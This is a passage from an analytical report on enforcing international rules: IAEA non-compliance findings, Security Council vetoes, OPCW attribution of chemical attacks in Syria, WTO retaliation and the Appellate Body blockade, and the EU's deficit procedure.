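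In 2006, the Security Council acted on the Board's finding. In 2025 and 2026, the Board still reached its findings by clear majorities, but little or no new evidence was available after the attacks. The Council's permanent members could not even agree on which sanctions were in force.

### South Korea: breaches without a finding

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. It had also separated plutonium in 1982. It had declared neither activity at the time. The work produced only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and 0.7 grams of plutonium, whereas a bomb needs kilograms. But some of the uranium had reached 77 per cent enrichment, not far below weapons grade.

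The IAEA's Director General called South Korea's failure to report nuclear experiments a matter of serious concern. In November 2004, the Board agreed, but it welcomed South Korea's cooperation and closed the discussion without formally finding non-compliance. The Board therefore did not have to report South Korea to the Security Council.

There were good reasons for this leniency, since South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself and inspectors found no sign that they were continuing. But earlier that year, after Libya revealed and gave up a weapons programme, the Board had found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information only. The Board could have done the same with South Korea. Libya's breach was far more serious, but South Korea was also an American ally with friends on the Board. Iran has often cited the South Korean case as proof of a double standard.

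The process failed at adjudication, probably in part because of the statute's wording. A finding obliges the Board to report the state, so governors who thought a referral too harsh had a reason not to make the finding. An independent adjudicator could have recorded the breach and left the Security Council to decide whether to be lenient.

### North Korea: a finding, an exit and a veto

In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, with China voting against. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving but imposed no sanctions.

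North Korea suspended its withdrawal and froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice. The treaty requires three months, but North Korea claimed that the notice period it had already served in 1993 counted. In February the Board reported it to the Security Council again, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council still did not impose sanctions. It first banned nuclear trade with North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

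The inspectors and the Board did their work, but the Security Council failed to act on it when sanctions might have mattered most. China, which worried about a collapse on its border, did not have to cast a veto, because everyone knew it could.

Later sanctions were much tougher, and in 2009 the Council set up a panel of experts to track violations. The panel's mandate needed renewal every year. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, although 13 members voted for it and China abstained. The panel had been investigating North Korean arms supplies to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Russia had ended a UN investigation of chemical attacks in Syria the same way in 2017. The sanctions on North Korea remain in force because they have no end date, and the United States, for example, could veto any attempt to lift them.

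The sanctions therefore remain in force because of one veto, but they have no official monitors because of another. The Council could have avoided losing the monitors by giving the experts a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions. The IAEA needs no such renewal and still monitors North Korea from outside the country. On 18 November 2026, its head told the Board that North Korea had been expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September, in clear violation of the Council's resolutions, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

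### The case for the veto

The usual defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it and might leave if they lost it. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan, Germany and Italy left it. In 1945, the great powers made clear to smaller states that there would be no charter without a veto. None of the five permanent members has left since. The veto may not be the reason, but a permanent member would have less reason to stay if its rivals could put it under sanctions. The veto also stops the Council from ordering measures that might lead to war with a nuclear power.

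This argument applies much more strongly to sanctions and the use of force than to monitoring. A panel of experts cannot seize a ship or freeze a bank account, and few governments would leave the UN over an embarrassing report. Russia's vetoes in 2024 and 2026 protected it and its partners from scrutiny that posed little apparent risk to its security.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses having the Security Council adopt generic resolutions in advance, setting out what happens to any state that the IAEA finds in non-compliance. Permanent members would have to decide whether to veto a resolution before they knew which of their friends it might affect, and could not block its application later. States in good standing would lose nothing. But because a finding by the IAEA's Board would bring automatic consequences, governments would fight harder over the Board's votes, and the South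 Korean problem would get worse.

The Iran case is the best evidence for keeping the veto. Russia and China helped write the six sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010, voted for them and broadly accepted them as binding. In 2025, snapback restored those resolutions without the consent of Russia and China, which declared them void. Because of reversed voting, the two countries could not block the decision, but other governments still needed their help to carry it out.

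## Chemical weapons: naming the attacker after a Security Council veto

In 2017, Russia's veto ended the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, and other governments then moved the work to an organisation in which no state has a veto.

### Inspectors, judges and the Security Council

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with 193 members. Its Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors. An Executive Council of 41 states, elected for two-year terms, considers suspected breaches. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, supervises the Secretariat and the Council.

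Governments sit on both judging bodies, as they do on the IAEA's Board. Under Article VIII, as published by the University of Oslo, a contested decision in the Conference needs two thirds of the states that vote for or against. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against in the Executive Council, but is not counted in the Conference.

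Article XII sets out the sanctions. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* borrows from it and two other articles for its AI treaty. If a state misses the Executive Council's deadline for correcting a problem, the Conference can suspend its rights under the convention. If a breach could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend that members take collective measures. It must bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It cannot expel a member. So the OPCW both judges breaches and imposes mild penalties, but only the Security Council can make severe penalties compulsory.

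Article IX lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' warning. The Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members agree, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and if the council deadlocks, the inspection goes ahead.

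No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack in Douma. But the accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, the accused can retaliate with a request of its own, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they cleared it.

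### The joint investigation of 2015 to 2017

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and international teams supervised their destruction. Chlorine attacks followed in 2014, and the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate them. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it.

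In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify the attackers. By October 2016, the investigation had blamed Syrian forces for three attacks and the Islamic State group for one. Britain, France and the United States then proposed sanctions on Syria, which Russia and China vetoed in February 2017.

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town. On 24 October, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the joint investigation's mandate, arguing that the Security Council should read the investigation's report first. The report, issued on 26 October, found Syria responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town, and in November it vetoed two more extensions, the second for only 30 days. The finding on Khan Shaykhun stood, but without an extension the investigators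 could not make any more findings.

### Moving the task to The Hague

In May 2018, eleven governments requested a special session of the Conference, which opened four weeks later. Britain proposed that the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of any attack in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission considered at least likely and that the joint investigation had not reported on. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records five attempts to amend the proposal, none of which won more than 23 votes. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24. India and South Africa voted against it, so the opposition extended beyond Syria's allies.

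The table includes the main votes on Syria in all three bodies.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions on Syria | 9, 3, 3 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint investigation by a year | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by a year | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
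| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the Secretariat identify attackers | 82, 24, 26 | Adopted |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to correct its breaches | 29, 3, 9 | Adopted |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87, 15, 34 | Adopted |
| 30 November 2023 | OPCW Conference | Collective measures on chemical transfers | 69, 10, 45 | Adopted |

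The proposals the Conference adopted in 2018, 2021 and 2023 would all have failed if every abstaining state had voted against them. In 2018, the 82 supporters made up 77 per cent of the states that voted for or against, but only 62 per cent once the 26 abstentions counted by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, are included.

The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which gathers evidence and names the attacker. Naming the attacker also nearly settles who broke the convention, because the convention bans every use of chemical weapons. The Executive Council and the Conference then vote on the consequences. Russia could no longer end the investigation by vetoing a renewal, although the team still depends on the OPCW's budget.

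### Did the convention allow it?

Russia objected that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", as AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) reported. Russia regarded the OPCW as a technical body and held that only the Security Council could assign blame. This legal question determined how many votes were needed. If naming attackers was a new power, members had to amend the convention, which a single vote against could block, whereas two thirds of the votes were enough if the OPCW already had the power.

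The majority replied in the decision itself, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). They relied on the Conference's authority to decide any matter within the scope of the convention and on its duty to review compliance. They also cited the Secretariat's duty to report doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve, and a paragraph in the verification annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the weapon's origin.

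The annex is weak support for a permanent team, because reporting a clue falls far short of naming the attacker. The argument from compliance is stronger, because the Conference can hardly judge whether a state broke the ban on using chemical weapons without deciding who used them. Still, the Conference was ruling on the extent of its own powers. It could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's permission, but Russia could not have requested one alone.

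### The findings and the sanction

In April 2020, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In later reports, the team blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. Assad's government refused to cooperate, so the team relied on interviews, samples, remains of munitions and satellite images.

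The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah, disclose any others and correct its original declaration. The decision passed with one vote to spare. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and that all its obligations remained in force.

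No member had received this sanction before, but it did Assad very little harm. In November 2023, the Conference added collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023). Under Article XII, it could only recommend such measures, so each government had to decide whether to apply them. American and European sanctions hurt Syria much more, but those governments did not need an OPCW ruling to impose them. The findings may matter more in criminal courts, because the Secretariat shares its evidence with a UN body that prepares cases against individuals.

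### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and records to the inspectors. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that the inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The find confirmed the Secretariat's long-held view that Assad's declaration was incomplete, but it did not independently prove who carried out each attack. Britain welcomed the August destruction of 42 munitions (FCDO, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

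Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed everything the Executive Council demanded in 2020. Syria had not done so, and Abdulghany reports that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the Secretariat remained unresolved on 29 June 2026. But in November 2025 the Conference had made an exception. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), it let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Executive Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026.

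There was a good case for leniency, since the government that had used the weapons was gone and its successor was helping to find them. But the Director-General could check the original condition, and the members had replaced it with one they could interpret as they liked. A future majority could do the same for a friendly government that had changed much less.

### When Russia is the accused

Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. The convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare. OPCW-approved laboratories have confirmed tear gas in samples that Ukraine collected from a trench after a drone attack in September 2024. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the European Union called in November 2026 for the OPCW to help identify those responsible.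 Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

The 2018 decision gave the Secretariat its own power to name attackers only in Syria. But it also allows the Director-General to provide experts to help any member that asks identify who carried out an attack on its territory.

Russia has no veto over such a request and no seat on the Executive Council. It lost its seat in 2023 by a single vote and received only 46 votes when it stood again in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). This makes it harder for Russia to shield an attacker, but Russia can fairly complain that the rivals who helped keep it off the Council would be judging it there.

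A lack of money could stop the investigators without any vote. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that members had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget, and that the Director-General had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities. A member loses its vote only when it owes at least two full years' contributions, so a large contributor can pay late for a long time without penalty.

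### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002, the United States had the head of the Secretariat removed. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997, and members had unanimously reappointed him for a second term that was due to run until May 2005. The convention forbids governments to influence the Director-General's work but has no procedure for dismissal.

The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour, and asked him to resign. He refused. Bustani has said the real reason for the request was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the American case for war. American officials denied this.

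In March 2002, a motion of no confidence in Bustani, the chief inspector, won 17 votes in the Executive Council, 11 short of the two-thirds majority. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April, the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 states were about a third of the membership. The United States paid about 22 per cent of the budget, and many delegates feared that the OPCW would not survive without it. The same voting rule later let members investigate Syria despite Russia's opposition.

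Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a decision by its members. In July 2003, the tribunal rejected this argument and ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, but not if members can end it whenever they like. It also criticised the vague reasons for the dismissal and the lack of a fair procedure. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

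Bustani did not return to the post. By the time of the ruling, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year and the United States had invaded Iraq. The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so the United States bore only about a fifth of the cost, through its share of the budget. The ruling may make a future dismissal harder to justify, but it came too late to protect the inspectors' independence in 2002. There is no proof that the Secretariat changed any finding because of the dismissal, but every later Director-General has known that the first was dismissed.

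In October 2020, Russia invited Bustani to address the Security Council. He wanted to support two former inspectors who said that OPCW managers had left out evidence casting doubt on the chlorine attack in Douma. The OPCW's leadership stood by its report. Western members forced a procedural vote, and only Russia, China and South Africa voted to hear him. Russia's ambassador read out Bustani's statement instead.

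## World trade disputes: the winning state carries out the sanction

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), independent experts judge whether a member has broken the trade rules. If the loser does not comply, the state that brought the case may punish it, usually by raising tariffs on its exports. Unlike the OPCW, the WTO does not ask all of its 166 members to help.

### From complaint to retaliation

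The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out the procedure. A complaining state must first hold talks with the other side. If these fail after 60 days, it can ask for a panel, normally three experts who do not represent their governments. Citizens of the two parties cannot sit on the panel unless both sides agree. If the parties cannot agree on panel members within 20 days, either can have the Director-General choose them, so the accused state cannot stall the case by rejecting every candidate.

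Either party can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. It has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and must be independent of any government.

A ruling takes effect only when the Dispute Settlement Body, where all member governments sit, adopts it. The body decides by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. For rulings, this rule is reversed, as in snapback, so the members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, which makes adoption practically certain. Before 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, the loser could block a ruling by objecting.

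| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Can the loser block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | All members, unless all object | By the second meeting that considers the request | Only at the first meeting |
| Panel ruling | Three panellists | Six months as a rule, nine at most | No |
| Appeal | Three Appellate Body members | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most | Not while the Body has enough members |
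| Adoption | All members, unless all object | 60 days for a panel report, 30 after an appeal | No |
| Deadline for complying | The parties, or an arbitrator | Usually up to 15 months | No |
| Dispute over compliance | The original panel if possible | 90 days | No |
| Amount of retaliation | The original panel or an arbitrator | 60 days after the deadline | No |
| Permission to retaliate | All members, unless all object | 30 days after the deadline, or after arbitration | No |
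| Retaliation | The winning state | Until the loser complies or the two settle | No |

Retaliation may not exceed the harm the breach causes. The winner should first look for a target in the same sector of trade, then in other sectors, and only then under a different agreement. Under the last option, known as cross-retaliation, the winner of a dispute about bananas could stop protecting the loser's patents. Article 23 forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, or to retaliate without permission.

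These limits protect an innocent state from a powerful accuser, which must win its case before an independent panel and then accept a ceiling on the penalty. A guilty dominant party gains nothing by objecting after the ruling, because the default rule favours the winner.

A guilty state still gets nearly two and a half years, made up of two months of talks, a year for the panel and appeal, and 15 months to comply. Arbitrators normally count only the harm that continues after the compliance deadline, so the state faces no sanction for earlier harm. The timetable also conflicts with itself, because members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of that deadline, but a panel has 90 days to decide whether the state has complied. The parties usually agree which procedure comes first. In June 2026, the EU told members that it had made such an agreement with Indonesia, which had already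 begun arbitration over retaliation in a dispute about palm oil (WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*).

### Antigua against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of 69,000 people according to Sullum in *Pirate island*, licensed online casinos and bookmakers. In 2003, it complained that American laws shut them out of a market that the United States had promised to open. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could ban remote gambling to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. According to the arbitrators' decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), members adopted the ruling in April 2005 and the United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply. In 2007, a second panel found that it had not complied.

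Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) answered that this was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product, and that the harm was at most $0.5 million a year, according to USTR's *United States* (2007). In December 2007, the arbitrators set the figure at $21 million. Much of the gap between Antigua's figure and theirs arose because Antigua assumed that the United States would have complied by opening its whole market for online gambling, while the arbitrators, with one dissenting, assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races.

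The award was worth more than 2 per cent of Antigua's annual output, but the American economy produced that much in less than a minute. Antigua relies on American goods, so ordinary tariffs would have raised prices for its own people while barely affecting American exporters. InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S* reports that the arbitrators found Antigua had no effective sanction in services. They allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights instead.

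Members gave their formal permission on 28 January 2013, according to Raja in *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*. Antigua proposed to sell American films and music online without paying royalties. However, the copies would have remained illegal in most other countries, and to sell $21 million worth a year at home, Antigua would have needed every inhabitant to spend about $300. The American government warned that it would regard the sales as piracy and that they would deter foreign investors. Lumsden (2018) reports that Antigua declined to use the sanction and tried unsuccessfully to negotiate a cash settlement.

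*US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reports that by 2017 Antigua said the United States owed it about $200 million, and the United States had offered about $2 million. It is doubtful that the United States legally owes a debt, because the award allows Antigua to retaliate up to a yearly limit and the WTO's rules make compensation voluntary. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* lists the case as pending.

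In 2007, the United States announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling, which obliged it to negotiate with members that would lose business. It reached agreements with the larger economies of the EU, Japan and Canada by opening other service markets to them, but not with Antigua, which had brought the case.

### Threats from larger states

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of steel, meant to last three years. The EU and seven other WTO members complained, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States on 10 November 2003. By then the EU had drawn up a list of about $2.2 billion worth of American goods to tax in return, chosen partly to hurt US states that would matter in the next presidential election. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, before WTO members had adopted the ruling.

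The threat was probably not the only reason. American manufacturers that bought steel had lobbied against the tariffs, and Bush said they had served their purpose. The EU was also in an unusually strong position, because special rules on emergency tariffs would have let it retaliate within days of the ruling's adoption, without waiting for a compliance deadline. Even so, the tariffs protected American steel producers for about 20 months in breach of the rules, and the United States faced no penalty for them.

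A credible threat does not always bring compliance, as the better-known disputes show.

| Dispute | Complainant and loser | Retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs | EU and others against the United States | EU threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of goods | The United States lifted the tariffs in 2003 |
| Beef treated with hormones | United States against the EU | $116.8 million a year, used from 1999 | The EU kept its ban, and in 2009 offered more access for untreated beef |
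| Bananas | Ecuador against the EU | $201.6 million a year, authorised in 2000 | Ecuador never used it and settled in 2001 |
| Cotton subsidies | Brazil against the United States | Up to about $829 million, planned for 2010 | The United States paid Brazil's cotton growers $147.3 million a year, then $300 million in 2014 |
| Online gambling | Antigua against the United States | $21 million a year, authorised in 2013 | Antigua never used it, and the case is unresolved |

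Brazil, like Antigua, had permission to suspend American intellectual property rights, but it has a large market for American medicines, films and software, so its threat worked, although it mainly brought money rather than compliance. *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) argues that retaliation has several legitimate purposes, including a settlement that both sides accept. By that standard, Brazil succeeded in the cotton case. The settlement did less for cotton farmers in West Africa, whose governments had complained about the same subsidies for years and received none of the money. When only the victim can carry out the sanction, it can also agree to give up that right in exchange for money.

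### How often the losers comply

William Davey, a former head of the WTO's legal division, reviewed the organisation's first ten years of cases and concluded in 2005 that governments had implemented 83 per cent of adverse rulings. Teaching slides from the WTO Chairs Programme (2024) also describe compliance as high, but give no figure. A count like Davey's treats a dispute over one product the same as a dispute over a whole industry, and late compliance the same as prompt compliance. Taylor, a law professor in Houston, finds that some losing governments have used gaps in the rules to delay compliance for long periods, and a few have avoided it permanently.

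The economist Chad Bown instead measured how far the losing side opened its market to trade after a dispute. His 2004 study covered disputes between 1973 and 1998, most of them from before the WTO existed. Markets opened more when the complainant was an important customer for the other side's exports, and so could do real damage by retaliating. This fits the contrast between Antigua and the EU. But a compliance rate near 83 per cent would be hard to explain by retaliation alone, since winners have used it in only a small number of cases. Most governments probably comply because they also bring complaints and want others to accept the rulings they win.

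### How one member stopped the appeals

A single government cannot block a ruling, but it can block the appointment of Appellate Body judges, because WTO members appoint them by ordinary consensus. In 2016, the Obama administration refused a second term to a South Korean judge because it disagreed with his rulings. Since 2017, the United States has blocked all replacements, according to *The Multi-party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. Two of the last three judges finished their terms on 10 December 2019, leaving only one, although an appeal needs three. The last judge left in November 2020.

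States can still appeal. Under Article 16, members cannot consider a panel's ruling for adoption until any appeal is complete, and an appeal to an empty body is never complete. The losing state can therefore block a ruling by filing what trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". Without adoption there is no deadline for compliance and no permission to retaliate, so the losing state has regained the veto it had before 1995.

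In 2018 and 2019, the United States put extra tariffs of 7.5 to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of Chinese goods. After a panel ruled in September 2020 that the tariffs broke WTO rules, the United States appealed, and both the Trump and Biden administrations kept the tariffs in place, as the Korean journalist 도 recounts in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*. Other governments, including India, Indonesia and the EU, have also appealed to the WTO's empty Appellate Body. In September 2026, the WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals and gave a figure of four for the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

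### The American complaints

The United States complains mainly that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted, although Article 3 bars rulings from adding to or reducing members' rights and obligations. The standard example is "zeroing". When American officials calculated whether a foreign firm was selling in the United States below its home price, they ignored sales above that price, which made the gap look larger. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method. American officials argue that the text never banned it and requires panels to accept any permissible reading by a national authority. Defenders of the rulings answer that the text requires a fair comparison, and that somebody has to decide what vague words mean.

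The complaints about procedure are easier to check. Article 17 says of appeals: "In no case shall the proceedings exceed 90 days." The Appellate Body often took longer, and from 2011 it stopped asking the parties to consent to the delay. Its defenders explain that cases had become longer and more complicated, but that does not make the delay lawful. Members whose terms had expired also went on to finish their cases, under a rule the Appellate Body had written itself. The dispute rules let it write its own procedures, and without this rule some appeals would have had to start again with new judges. But only the member governments can appoint a judge, so the American objection has some force.

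The United States also objects that the Appellate Body treated its earlier rulings almost as binding precedent. The body expected panels to follow them unless there were "cogent reasons" not to. Without some consistency, though, governments could not predict what the rules required, and predictability is one of the purposes stated in the dispute rules.

In 2019, New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles that addressed each of these complaints. They included the 90-day limit, a bar on assigning new cases to judges in the last 60 days of a term, and a statement that rulings were not precedent. The United States rejected the draft, saying that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing rules. This suggests that better procedure alone would not have ended the blockade. One view is that the United States really objected because many rulings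 limited the measures it uses to protect its industries, and that it wanted to use the empty seats as leverage in negotiations. That motive is compatible with a sincere belief in judicial overreach, since a government will mostly notice overreach in cases it loses.

Some lawyers proposed filling the seats by majority vote in the WTO's General Council, but the members have never tried it. The dispute rules require consensus, and if outvoted, the United States might have left the organisation or ignored the new judges.

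### Appeals among the willing

In March 2020, sixteen WTO members, including the EU, China, Brazil and Canada, announced a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces their statement. The MPIA uses Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets two members send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Participants agree in advance to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators and to accept the result. They also agree not to block rulings in those disputes by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases.

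Three arbitrators hear each appeal. They are chosen at random from a standing pool of ten, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, so neither side can pick a friendly judge for a particular case. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 members, counting the EU and each of its 27 member states, with 60.4 per cent of world trade. Japan, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and Viet Nam have joined since 2020, but the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) does not list the United States, India, Indonesia or South Korea as participants.

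The arbitrators had decided two appeals by March 2026, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The EU was the complainant in both. In December 2022, it won most of the first case, about Colombian duties on frozen chips. Pauwelyn (2023) discusses this award in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. In July 2025, the EU won an appeal over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad, after a panel had mostly sided with China. So the arrangement can produce a ruling against a very large economy that has agreed to it beforehand.

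The WTO's Director-General argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of the MPIA's success, because members who join also promise not to obstruct rulings. That is fair, but the governments most willing to promise this may be those least likely to obstruct rulings anyway. The MPIA also does not help a state in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined.

### The position in late 2026

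On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO begin filling the Appellate Body's seats. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused it again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials said they had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which the Appellate Body went beyond the agreements. They did not accept that it should operate fully during talks on reform. Colombia replied that the talks did not justify leaving the seats empty, because the rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise.

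The reform talks have made little progress. Lari-Williams writes that the ministers' conference in March treated dispute settlement as a "footnote" (*The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, 2026), and a General Council meeting in October ended without decisions on reform (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Sumana and Van den Bossche expect the Appellate Body to stay inactive for years and think many of the reform ideas would weaken appeals (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025).

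Members have also discussed making panel rulings final. This would immediately stop governments from blocking rulings by appealing to a court that cannot hear appeals, and it would remove that court, which the United States objects to. But nobody could then correct a panel's mistakes or reconcile panels that read the same rule differently. A government that values its freedom to ignore rulings would have little reason to agree.

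At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States had imposed them after its own investigations of Brazilian policies, and Brazil argues that they break both the tariff rules and the dispute rules. The United States refused the first request. It cannot stop a second one, but if it loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil could then retaliate without the WTO's permission under a law it passed in 2022. The EU has had a similar law since 2021. Both laws require a panel ruling first, but no arbitrator would have set a limit on the sanction.

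## The European Union: budget rules and court fines

The EU's own institutions penalize breaches of EU law, and member governments may not retaliate against one another as WTO members can. If a government's deficit is too large, the European Commission assesses the breach and ministers from the member states decide what to do about it. They have never fined a government for an excessive deficit. If a government breaks other EU law, the Court of Justice can fine it, and the Commission can deduct unpaid fines from the EU money due to that country. Since 2021, court fines on Poland and Hungary have reached about €1.7 billion, and both governments refused to pay.

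### How the deficit procedure works

The EU treaties limit a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and its debt to 60 per cent. When a country exceeds a limit, the Commission writes a report and then asks the Council, which is made up of national ministers, to act. The ministers decide whether the deficit is excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, they can find that it has taken "no effective action", give it formal notice to take particular measures, and finally fine it. Only countries that use the euro can receive a notice or a fine.

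The Commission is more like a prosecutor than a judge, because its assessment does not bind the ministers, who decide on both the breach and the sanction. Most decisions need a qualified majority, which gives larger countries more weight, and the accused country cannot vote. Under the original rules, ministers could not impose a sanction without a qualified majority. They also had a reason to be lenient, since their own country's budget might be judged next.

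### France and Germany in 2003

*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's report on Germany to November 2002 and its report on France to April 2003. Ministers agreed that both deficits were excessive and told the two governments to correct them by 2004. By autumn 2003, both countries were heading for deficits of around 4 per cent. The Commission asked the ministers to give the two governments notice, the last step before sanctions, but offered the governments an extra year to comply.

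On 25 November, neither proposal won the required majority. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. The other eleven euro countries had 60 weighted votes on the notice to Germany, and the proposal needed 40. France and Italy had ten votes each, so they could block it with the help of any third country.

The ministers then passed a text of their own, over the objections of Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the ministers welcomed the two governments' "public commitment" to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings.

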